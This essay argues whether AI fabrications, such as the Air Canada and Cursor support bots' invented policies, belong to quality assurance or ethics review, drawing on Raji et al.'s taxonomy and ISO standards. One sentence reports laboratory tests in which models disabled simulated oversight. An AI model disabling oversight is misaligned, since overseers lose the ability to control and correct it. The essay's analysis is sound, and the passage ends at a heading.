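# The Costs of Filing AI Reliability Failures as Ethics Problems

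## Reliability failures, ethics problems and two ways of handling them

AI systems that write text sometimes present made-up information as fact, such as a nonexistent court case or refund policy. The organization running the system can treat such a failure as a defect for engineers to measure and repair, or as a matter of values for an ethics committee or a responsible-AI office, whose staff check the company's AI against its stated principles. This choice determines who handles the failure and what procedure they follow. Critics of the ethics label, prominently Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argue that ethical debate about AI too often assumes that the systems work.

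A reliability failure occurs when a system, under its normal conditions of use, does not do what its makers specified or what people can reasonably expect of it. An ethics problem is a question about whether a system, a use or a decision wrongs someone, and better performance alone may not settle it. The same event can be a reliability failure and raise an ethics problem, which causes much of the difficulty.

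### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, went to Air Canada's website to find a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's support chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept bereavement claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused. In February 2023 an airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue to update the chatbot.

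British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires a claimant to show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used the term, but Rivers read the complaint as making that claim. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars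 in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. He did not ask whether anyone had meant to deceive Moffatt. His question was close to one a quality engineer would ask, although he answered it from a screenshot, a web page and some emails rather than from test records.

The most famous example of AI fabrication, the Air Canada chatbot case, probably did not involve a language model fabricating anything. Popular accounts treat it as a case of AI making up a policy, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, still did so in July 2026. The evidence for that reading is poor. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports a statement from an Air Canada spokesperson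 that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm comment, raises the possibility that the chatbot was rule-based, meaning that it matched keywords in the question to replies someone had written in advance. If so, the wrong sentence was probably in a script, and the repair was to edit the script. It was a reliability failure either way, since customers can reasonably expect an airline's website to state the airline's rules.

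A better-documented case came in April 2025 from the company behind Cursor, an AI coding assistant. Users who were logged out when they switched devices wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a reply signed "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. Cofounder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit for the incorrect answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI harms, also mentions reported subscription cancellations.

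Cursor's customers had two different complaints. The first was about the invented policy, a reliability failure that hid a second one, the login bug, by explaining it away. The other was about the bot's human name, "Sam". Even if the bot had given only correct answers, customers would still have believed they were writing to a person, so better accuracy would not have resolved that complaint.

### An assistant that invents policies

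Single cases don't show scale, so this hypothetical example uses round numbers. A customer-service assistant built on a language model answers 1,000,000 questions a month and invents a company policy in 2% of its answers. That makes 20,000 invented policies a month, or more than 600 a day. A customer who asks ten questions has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰, if the errors are independent). Most customers who receive one will never complain, because it looks just like a real policy.

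Engineers have several words for what is wrong with this assistant. A fault is a lasting condition inside the system. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state", and notes that the cause may date back to the specification or design. A failure is an event. Electropedia's *failure* (2020) gives the older definition, written with hardware in mind, as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, with a note that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. That exclusion makes sense for the assistant, which invents a refund rule at 10:02 and answers the next customer correctly at 10:03, so no ability has ended.

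Software engineers therefore use a looser definition. *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, reproduces a 2009 standard's definition of a failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell go further and count any departure from correct service as a service failure, whether the system broke its specification or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. By this definition, each of the assistant's 20,000 inventions is a failure even if nobody wrote down that it must not make up policies. The fault behind them might be a missing page in the policy library, or a design that produces an answer even when no page applies.

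Quality managers start from requirements instead. In the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, and a defect is a nonconformity related to an intended or specified use. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Defect* reproduces this definition with a note that the distinction has legal connotations, particularly for product and service liability. A quality glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency makes the same point and advises care with the word "defect". A company lawyer may therefore prefer "nonconformity" for reasons unrelated to engineering.

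ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the current edition, replaced the 2015 text in May 2026 and changed some of the definitions. Its definition of a requirement includes unstated needs and expectations if custom or common practice implies them, which is similar to the software engineers' view. Customers expect a company's support desk to describe the company's real policies, so an invented policy is a nonconformity even if no written rule forbids it.

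Reliability is also easy to confuse with its neighbors. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, count reliability and safety as separate attributes of dependability, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Applied to the assistant, the differences look like this:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a given set of questions. It may well be below 98% here, because the assistant can also misread policies that exist.
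- Reliability is whether correct service continues over time and across ordinary use. If the invention rate sits at 1% for most of the year and jumps to 10% whenever the company changes its prices, the yearly average hides a reliability problem.
- Robustness is whether the answers hold up when conditions turn awkward: misspellings, an angry customer, a question in another language.
- Safety concerns the harm that follows. An invented baggage allowance costs someone a fee. An invented rule about carrying insulin could do much worse at the same failure rate.

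### Why language models fabricate

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It picks from the likeliest candidates with some randomness, which the "temperature" setting controls. Training on enormous amounts of text makes the output fluent, but nothing in the prediction step checks it against the world. Asked about a refund rule that appears nowhere in its material, the model can still produce one that sounds plausible. Tshilidzi Marwala writes in *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, an August 2025 essay from the United Nations University, that models are especially likely to get rare facts wrong because a system built to find the probable continuation can treat them as noise. Marwala also writes that such systems have no inherent mechanism for admitting ignorance. That is true of prediction alone but too strong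 for a finished product, since developers can train a model to decline and can have it look up documents before it answers. These measures reduce fabrication, but the same process still produces both true and false answers.

### What to call it

The usual word, "hallucination", implies no intent, because a person who hallucinates is misled by their own senses. Marwala objects that the metaphor makes an ordinary prediction error sound like a mysterious glitch in a mind and shifts blame from developers to the machine. Three philosophers make a related case in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that a language model was never tracking the world, unlike Macbeth, who sees a dagger because senses that normally do so have gone wrong.

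They propose "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The term implies indifference to the truth, whereas "hallucination" implies misfortune. The philosophers grant that ChatGPT cannot care about anything, and that treating it as a partner in conversation may be a pretense. Their description also fits a bare model better than a deployed assistant whose makers have tied its answers to a policy library. The main problem for anyone running the assistant is that the term applies to all 1,000,000 answers, including the true ones, so it doesn't help them find the 20,000 that need fixing.

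"Confabulation" comes from psychology, where it means filling a gap in memory with a false account without intending to deceive. The term describes how AI systems produce false answers fairly well. PYMNTS uses "hallucination" for a false output, such as a made-up citation, and "confabulation" for a plausible answer that fills a gap in what the system knows, but this distinction doesn't hold up because a made-up citation is also a plausible answer that fills a gap.

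That leaves "fabrication", one of the terms Marwala recommends. It describes the output, false content presented as fact, without assuming anything about the machine's inner life. But in US research-misconduct rules, fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and it is one of three forms of misconduct, alongside falsification and plagiarism. The rules exclude honest error, and a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A university administrator who reads that "the system fabricated a citation" therefore has good reason to see an accusation. The word alone can lead someone to send a report to the people who deal with wrongdoing before anyone has looked at the cause. "Fabrication" is still the least bad choice, as long as it refers to the content and leaves open whether anyone did wrong.

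Marwala and the philosophers both assert that the choice of word shifts blame, but neither measures the effect. Word choice could plausibly affect legal claims in at least one way. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, told National Magazine that if customers know they are dealing with an AI, and know that such systems make mistakes, it is open to question whether relying on the answer was reasonable. Moffatt had to prove reasonable reliance, among other things. Such claims might be harder to win if the public has learned to regard hallucination as a normal quirk of chatbots, although on Sookman's reasoning this would be because people know chatbots are unreliable, whatever they call the problem.

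### The same failure on two routes

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant promised a 60-day refund window that the company does not offer.

On the ethics route, a complaints clerk forwards the customer's letter to the responsible-AI office. An officer there opens a case, with the letter and a screenshot as evidence, and writes a memo on which of the company's principles the event touches, probably honesty toward customers. The officer then asks the product team what the assistant is for, who uses it and what warnings they see. An ethics committee reads the memo and the team's answers and discusses whether the company is treating its customers as it should. Its members come from the legal, policy and product departments, perhaps with an outside academic. The committee requires the company to honor the refund, label the assistant clearly as AI, and send questions about deaths in the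 family to a human agent. The product team carries out these conditions and reports back, and the officer closes the case.

These conditions are sensible, but everyone involved can do their job properly without learning that the assistant made up another 19,999 policies that month. A good committee would ask about other cases, but the procedure is the same whatever the answer.

Quality assurance begins earlier, with a requirement. The product owner and the head of support write that every statement about policy must match the current policy text, and that the assistant must transfer the customer to a person when no text applies. They also set a limit, say one invented policy per 1,000 answers. Analysts then draw 1,000 answers at random from the month's million and check each against the policy library. They find 20 invented policies. The estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence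 interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%, or 13,000 to 31,000 invented policies a month. The analysts record a nonconformity with those figures.

The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the standard auditors use to certify quality systems, calls for two separate responses to a failure, as the glossary entry *Nonconformity* explains. A correction deals with the immediate effect, so support staff write to the customers they can identify and put things right. A corrective action removes the cause, which somebody must first find. Engineers might sort the 20 bad answers and discover that 14 concern subjects with no page in the policy library. They would then add the missing pages and make the assistant decline when its search returns nothing. Gorbunova's *Why Generative AI Fails*, an article that applies reliability engineering to these models, lists further options: checking outputs against verified sources,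 having a second model review the first as a form of redundancy, turning down the randomness, and retraining on a schedule. The article proposes these by analogy with physical systems, such as factory machines that get regular maintenance, and reports no test of how well they work together.

The analysts then draw a fresh sample of 1,000 and find five inventions. The rate has fallen to 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. This is a real improvement, but the rate still does not meet the limit, so the nonconformity stays open.

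The comparison makes quality assurance look slightly better than it is. Somebody decided that one invention per 1,000 answers, or 1,000 misled customers a month, was tolerable, and they could not have learned that from a sample. The analysts also would not have noticed anything wrong with an assistant that signed its accurate replies "Sam" unless someone had already written a requirement against it. An ethics committee can raise both points, and in some companies it can also stop the use altogether. Both routes are likely to be messier in practice than described here, and a company can combine them by having the committee set the limit and the analysts check it.

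### How reliability entered ethics documents

Someone might send a wrong refund rule to an ethics committee partly because influential ethics documents explicitly list reliability. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The requirements include privacy, transparency, accountability, and "technical robustness and safety", which covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Reliability falls under the prevention of harm because systems that fail can hurt people, so a duty not to hurt people includes a duty to build systems that work.

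The reasoning is hard to fault, but its effect on how reliability failures are filed depends on what a company does next. If the company adopts the seven requirements as its AI principles and creates an office to apply them, that office becomes responsible for reliability as well as fairness and privacy, even if it employs no one who can test software. The expert group did not recommend this arrangement. Its methods for meeting the requirements included testing, validation and quality-of-service indicators, which are ordinary quality assurance tools.

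Quality management has meanwhile moved toward ethics. ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026, and *ISO 9001:2026 veröffentlicht*, by the German certification body DQS, identifies quality culture, ethical behavior and the responsibility of leaders as the edition's new points of focus. Quality and ethics documents now both mention reliability and ethics, so a company cannot use those mentions to decide where an invented policy belongs.

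## The argument for keeping reliability out of ethics review

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, is the best-known argument for asking first whether an AI system works. They write that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to how often deployed systems fail to do their job. People debate how to deploy a system ethically without first asking whether it works or brings any benefit at all.

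Their evidence for this habit is mostly the wording of documents. They cite a review that found few AI ethics guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. Fairness audits have the same gap. Auditors of hiring software usually check that the tool selects applicants from protected groups at 80% or more of the rate for the group selected most often, but they rarely check whether its scores predict job performance. A tool that scored applicants at random would usually pass the first check. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a paper on how teams choose between early AI ideas, similarly criticizes responsible-AI work for dealing mostly with ethical risks. Raji and colleagues name the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on AI in medical software as an exception because they stress performance. The European expert group's ethics guidelines are another, since they list accuracy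 and reliability by name.

Asking first whether a product works can settle the ethical question, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market. Raji and colleagues add that claims about performance are often easier to test. This reasoning is strongest for a system that does not work at all, such as the facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority, which went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%. The customer-service assistant that invents a policy in 2% of its answers is a harder case. Most of its other answers may be useful, so the company still has to weigh benefits against harms, and it needs to know how often the assistant fails and whom its failures harm.

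### Four ways for AI not to work

Raji and colleagues considered three definitions of functionality and found fault with each. "Fit for its intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" is incomplete because the vendor may have specified something that doesn't solve the problem. "Meets stakeholders' expectations" is too broad because people also expect fairness and privacy, which brings the wider ethical questions back in. Any definition of reliability that mentions reasonable expectations has the same problem.

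They therefore worked backwards from failures, starting with the AIAAIC repository, a spreadsheet of AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. Of more than 800 cases, they kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause and merged the tags into four classes, which they illustrated with well-known cases from the press and the academic literature.

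Some tasks are impossible for any system. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics answered that the only plausible link between a face and "criminality" comes from bias in the category itself. Other tasks are impossible in practice. Predictive policing, for example, needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which nobody has.

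Engineering failures come from choices during development. In 2011 Idaho set out to build an algorithm to cap Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts, the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the caps, and officials called the method a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and entries that made no sense, then built the formula on the rest.

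A system can also pass its tests and fail after deployment, under conditions its makers did not plan for. For example, Google's search engine used a language model that handled negation badly. When asked what to do during a seizure, the search engine returned advice from a list of what not to do.

The last class is failures of communication, in which sellers or developers mislead people about what a system can do. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California ran Amazon's facial recognition product at its default setting on members of Congress, and the product falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. But its sales material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read.

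These classes overlap. The Idaho algorithm appears twice in the taxonomy, once for its data and once because the officials who heard appeals felt unable to question its results. An assistant that invents refund rules could fit under engineering (it answers when no policy page applies), deployment (customers ask things nobody tested) or communication (the company presents it as a source of policy). The impossible tasks also fit poorly under quality assurance. Testing can show that a criminality detector doesn't work, but no corrective action will fix it, and Raji and colleagues concede that objections to such tasks sometimes rest on morally contested grounds.

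A collection of failures can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the systems that worked. The 283 cases are about a third of the repository, and that fraction reflects what journalists noticed as much as what AI does. The researchers divided the cases among themselves and settled the categories in meetings. This produced a usable vocabulary, but they did not measure whether another team would sort the cases the same way. All the cases also predate ChatGPT, so the taxonomy has no class for fabrication. The biggest gap for the question of filing is that the researchers did not compare cases by who had handled them, so the taxonomy can't be used to judge whether an ethics committee would have caught Idaho's data errors sooner or later than a testing team.

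### Remedies for a product that does not work

Raji and colleagues' most practical point is that existing law already deals with broken products. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write of US law as it stood in 2022. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Warranty law entitles buyers to goods fit for their ordinary purpose, although damages are limited to roughly the value of the sale. Discrimination cases also get easier, because an employer whose screening tool disadvantages a protected group must first show that the tool predicts something relevant.

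Products liability was less promising, because defective software had never led to a verdict. Raji and colleagues expected this to change as courts began to treat a product's failure to do its obvious job as evidence of a defect. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, which succeeded under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, is a small Canadian example of their general point.

Raji and colleagues take their organizational remedies mostly from older industries. Aerospace engineers list the ways a part can fail, what each failure would do and whether anyone would detect it, and AI developers could do the same before release. Functional safety standards for cars and electronics could serve as templates for certifying AI products. Buyers can write performance requirements into contracts, and operators can monitor systems after launch. Raji and colleagues call self-regulation far from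 adequate, because companies have a conflict of interest and seldom publish their audits. These remedies are all forms of quality assurance, and a company could adopt every one without taking anything away from its ethics office.

### Later work

The taxonomy soon reached governments through a series of international reports on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), reprinted the taxonomy in full under the heading of product functionality. Raji belonged to the writing group, so its inclusion was not independent support.

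*International AI Safety Report* (2025) replaces the taxonomy with a table of reliability issues that lists hallucinations, common-sense reasoning failures and contextual knowledge failures. It cites Raji and colleagues on users' misconceptions about what AI can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. It cites the 2022 paper once, for invented precedents in legal briefs, which the paper does not discuss. The citation is probably misnumbered, because the same table cites an article about Air Canada for arithmetic errors. Both editions also list the Air Canada chatbot's misinformation about bereavement fares as a hallucination by general-purpose AI, but the airline's account of its chatbot contradicts this.

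In the 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control over very capable systems extremely premature, a judgment that has aged badly. The 2026 edition gives that risk its own section beside reliability and describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight. It also reports that many kinds of failure have become rarer, although no combination of methods yet makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. Asking how often AI fails has therefore become more useful since 2022, and asking whether it works at all has become less so.

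Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to answer the second question without taking up value alignment. They gave 15 models two sets of tasks and ran each task five times. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. One that fails every run scores 1, the maximum, so a high consistency score does not mean that an agent works. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

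Rabanser and colleagues show that engineers can measure much of reliability without settling any dispute about values. Values still enter at one point, in scoring the harm an agent does when it breaks a rule. The team weighted low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and those weights could not have come from test data.

### The argument in four premises

None of this research settles which department should handle an invented refund policy. The argument for keeping such failures out of ethics review goes further than Raji and colleagues do:

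1. The category of a failure decides who owns it, meaning who must resolve it and has the authority and budget to do so.
2. The owner decides what the organization measures.
3. What the organization measures decides what it fixes.
4. For reliability failures, ethics review does worse than quality assurance on all three: it provides a weaker owner, measures less and fixes less.

If all four premises are true, an organization that files its reliability failures as ethics problems will leave more of them unrepaired. Raji and colleagues defend none of the premises. They criticize what scholars and policymakers pay attention to, and they present functionality as a first step toward protecting people from harm, which is a moral aim.

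The premises linking a problem's category to its repair apply equally to both routes, so they also predict damage when someone files an ethics problem, such as the Cursor bot's human name, as a defect. Only the comparison in premise 4 counts against ethics review.

All four premises are empirical claims about organizations, although premise 4 also needs a judgment about what counts as worse. Each could turn out to be false:

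- Category and owner. A company could write up 200 fabrications, label half of them at random as ethics concerns and half as defects, and see where its staff send them. If both halves reach the same desk, the label does not decide the owner.
- Owner and measurement. This link fails if responsible-AI offices report failure rates as often as engineering teams do for the same kind of failure. It also fails if outsiders choose the measure, as when a regulator demands an error rate from whoever answers the letter.
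- Measurement and repair. This link fails if organizations fix unmeasured failures just as often. They sometimes do act without a number, as Cursor did when users complained.
- Ethics review and quality assurance. The test is to follow similar failures down both routes and compare how long each stays open and whether the fix holds. The failures must be similar, because companies may send their most tangled cases to the ethics committee, and slow repairs there could reflect the cases.

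Even if each of the three links from category to repair held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about half of cases (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Ethics reviewers may measure less. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) describes one branch of the field whose scholars pay minimal attention to how a system is built and ask whether its outputs or goals clash with society's norms. A reviewer with that training would see that an invented refund rule wrongs a customer, but might not think to ask for the search logs. This inference rests on a description of scholarship, and a company's ethics staff may work quite differently.

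### Reliability as a moral duty

Engineers' codes of ethics treat competent work as a moral obligation, which casts doubt on the division between reliability and ethics. In 1999, the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society adopted a code under which software engineers may approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. By that standard, an engineer who releases an untested assistant has acted unethically as well as carelessly.

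Roel Dobbe, a system-safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, objects in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) to describing harm from malfunctions as "unintended" when developers could have foreseen it. He argues that ordinary users can't be expected to spot a malfunction, so those who build and deploy the system are responsible for preventing the harm. A company that knows its assistant invents policies and chooses to leave it running shouldn't call the resulting harm unintended.

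The best reply is that the duty exists but does not settle the procedure. The duty is why a failure matters, and it determines who must answer for it, but an organization still has to work out how to find the cause and remove it. Hospitals, for example, have a moral duty to sterilize their instruments. They meet it with temperature logs and test strips, without convening the clinical ethics committee over each contaminated tray. The 1999 code supports this reply because the specifications and tests it calls for are ordinary parts of quality assurance.

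The objection still weakens the argument considerably. Tests cannot establish what failure rate is tolerable, whether the company may keep the assistant running during repairs, or whether it owes an explanation to customers it has already misled. Those are ethics problems, as are errors that fall mainly on one group of people. Dobbe adds that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate facial recognition can help someone persecute a minority, while pilots fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because their training prepares them for sudden changes. The argument gives reasonable grounds for leaving the counting, diagnosis and repair of routine failures to quality assurance, but not the decision about whether to use the system at all.

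### Labels where teams cooperate

Suppose the responsible-AI officer who receives the complaint about a 60-day refund phones the head of engineering the same afternoon. Analysts and engineers then follow the quality-assurance route, and the committee hears the results. In that case, filing the complaint as an ethics problem does no harm. In a company of a dozen people, the officer and the head of engineering may be the same person.

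Work labeled as ethics can even use engineering methods. *Ethics Testing* (2026) proposes treating unethical output from a generative system as a failed test. The tester transforms acceptable inputs into unethical ones and checks whether the system's output violates a stated principle such as "do no harm". An ethics office that worked this way would produce test results, which weakens the claim that ethics review must measure less.

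Even when colleagues get along, cooperation still depends on someone having the power to order the sample and pay for it, and to keep the case open when the invention rate has fallen but is still above the limit. If an engineering manager holds both powers, the company has in effect refiled the complaint as a defect while still calling it an ethics problem. If nobody holds them, the cooperation may last only until the engineers have a deadline.

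Filing complaints under two labels can also make a problem look smaller than it is. If clerks send 12 of a month's 30 complaints to the ethics office and 18 to the bug tracker, neither team sees all 30 until someone merges the lists.

Dobbe gives an example of how such divisions spread. The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI assigned technical and non-technical matters to different working groups, and the draft was split the same way. This single case fits the premise that assigning a problem to a group shapes what happens to it. It also suggests a risk in handing reliability to engineers alone, because Dobbe objects that such splits hide the interactions between people and software that cause harm. The engineers might halve the invention rate without learning that grieving customers act on the assistant's answers within minutes.

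The objection therefore succeeds only if a single owner can demand a failure rate, pay for the repair and keep the case open until the fix holds. An ethics label does no harm in that case, and the owner could work in the responsible-AI office.

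## How ISO standards classify AI failures

Technical standards are a good place to look for a link between how a failure is classified and how it is fixed, because their drafters often put categories and duties in the same document. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main AI standards. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

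### Ethics as a heading of quality

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model for AI systems, a structured list of properties that engineers can specify and measure. The first edition, published in June 2023, extends an older model for ordinary software (ISO/IEC, 2023). The product quality half of the list covers properties of the system itself, such as security and maintainability. The other half, quality in use, covers what happens when people rely on the system in a real setting, including their satisfaction and the risks they face.

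When an AI system invents a 60-day refund window, the error belongs under product quality, as a lapse in functional correctness. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European copy of a draft second edition, defines this as the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed precision. The definition comes from the software model, but a new note states that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". One wrong payslip shows that a payroll program has a bug, but one wrong answer from a language model shows very little, so it is more useful to find out how often the model gives wrong answers. A quality engineer could cite the note as a reason to measure that failure rate, though a vendor could also cite it to excuse failures.

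This model separates functional correctness from reliability, which covers availability, recovery from faults and, for AI, robustness. Robustness is how well a system maintains its correctness as circumstances change. An assistant that makes things up at a steady 2% rate therefore has a correctness problem. If the rate jumps after every price change, it also has a reliability problem. The boundary is not sharp, because reliability also includes "faultlessness", which could cover the steady 2%.

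Ethics appears in the other half of the model, quality in use, which includes "societal and ethical risk mitigation", the degree to which a system mitigates potential societal or ethical risks. A note lists what this covers, including accountability, fairness, privacy, human control of technology and labor practices. This reverses the arrangement in the European expert group's guidelines, which put reliability under ethics.

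Accuracy and reliability are not on the note's list, although "professional responsibility", read broadly, might cover an engineer who releases an untested assistant. An invented refund rule is therefore primarily a quality failure. It becomes an ethical risk in this model if there is another problem too, such as errors that mainly affect customers who write in a second language. The Cursor bot's human name falls under transparency, which appears in both halves of the model.

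Anyone who uses this model to classify failures can avoid choosing between the labels "quality" and "ethics". But the model only provides terms for describing failures, and does not make anyone responsible for them or require anyone to fix them.

National standards bodies voted on the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 between December 2025 and March 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development in June 2026. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, lists a final draft that will replace the 2023 text. The new edition adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for the quality of AI services. It also follows the latest software model in giving safety its own heading, with entries such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning". An invented rule about carrying insulin could go under that heading, while the refund rule and ethics would stay under their current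 ones.

### Guidance on measuring correctness

A companion document, TS 25058, covers how to evaluate each property in the model. ISO/IEC (2024) issued it as guidance, so nearly everything in it is a "should". For functional correctness it recommends several kinds of test, which would look like this for the customer-service assistant:

- Metamorphic testing checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. A tester asks about refunds in two different wordings and compares the answers. This would expose an assistant that promises 60 days in one answer and 30 in the next, but not one that invents the same rule every time.
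- An expert panel reviews test results when the system replaces expert judgment. Experienced support staff could do this.
- A field trial shows how the assistant behaves when real conditions differ from the test environment.

The guidance also recommends evaluating correctness on production data (the live system's own inputs and outputs), much as the analysts did with their sample of answers. It suggests a backup, such as a manual queue, for cases where the system is too uncertain. For the assistant, this means handing the customer to a person.

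TS 25058 gives no exact thresholds, explaining that they depend on the system. It recommends that business users help choose settings such as the cut-off at which a model accepts or rejects a case. Under transparency, it also recommends "clear owners" who are accountable for delivering the expected benefits and telling stakeholders about outcomes, but that passage does not mention repairing failures. A company could follow it by naming a product manager who reports every quarter but has no budget for fixes.

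ISO has approved work on a replacement that would add a set of quality measures. Common measures could make failure rates easier to compare between companies, even if each company still set its own limit.

### Nonconformities and concerns

A management-system standard describes how an organization should run itself, rather than describing a system as a quality model does. It covers who decides, what records they keep and what they do when something goes wrong. More than a million organizations use ISO 9001, the general management-system standard for quality (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*). ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023, applies a similar structure to AI.

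ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026) dates the new edition of ISO 9001 to 16 September 2026. The edition covers ethical behavior, which most likely means the conduct of managers and staff, since DQS groups it with quality culture and leadership. This gives no reason to classify a refund rule invented by an AI system as anything other than a nonconformity.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on nonconformity and corrective action that closely resembles the one in ISO 9001. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a European draft standard, adapts the clause for its own use. For the refund complaint, the steps they share run roughly as follows:

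1. Staff control and correct the failure and deal with its consequences. They might switch off refund answers and honor the customer's refund.
2. They review what happened, find the cause, and determine whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur.
3. They carry out whatever action is needed to remove the cause, such as adding the missing policy page.
4. They check whether the action worked.
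5. They change the management system itself if it contributed to the failure.

The company must also keep evidence of the failure, the actions and the results. Step 2 requires someone to look for similar cases, which makes it harder to settle one customer's complaint and miss the other invented policies. It does not require anyone to count them, so an engineer who finds three more and stops there has arguably met the requirement.

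Step 4 is just as important for the argument about filing. After the product team reports that it has made the change, somebody must check whether the assistant still invents policies before the company can properly close the nonconformity.

The standard also has a procedure that resembles ethics review. A company must assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, document the results, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. Before launch, the assistant's assessors might write that a wrong answer about bereavement fares would cost grieving customers money. However, they can complete the assessment without measuring how often the assistant is wrong.

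An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, safeguards that a company either adopts or gives reasons for leaving out. One control is to define and allocate roles for AI. Another is to have a process for reporting concerns about the company's role with respect to an AI system. Under the accompanying guidance, much of which the European draft repeats, staff should be able to report anonymously and without fear of reprisals. Reports should go to qualified people who have the power to investigate and resolve them, and who should respond within an appropriate time.

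A support agent who notices the invented refund rules could therefore record a nonconformity or report a concern. Once a nonconformity is recorded, somebody must look for the cause and check the fix. An agent who reports a concern should get protection, an investigation and a response. Those are valuable when a manager has told staff to ignore the problem, but they do not by themselves include a search for similar cases or a test of the repair. The people who receive the concern can also record it as a nonconformity, and probably should.

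An ethics problem can go through the same five steps once the company has written a requirement that covers it. If the company requires that its assistant never present itself as a person, a reply signed "Sam" breaks that requirement and goes through the steps, including the search for similar cases.

These provisions partly support the premise that a failure's category decides its owner. The category affects the procedure, but the company chooses who carries it out. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could make its responsible-AI office the owner of every nonconformity, as long as the office did the work.

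### A report about ethics with no requirements

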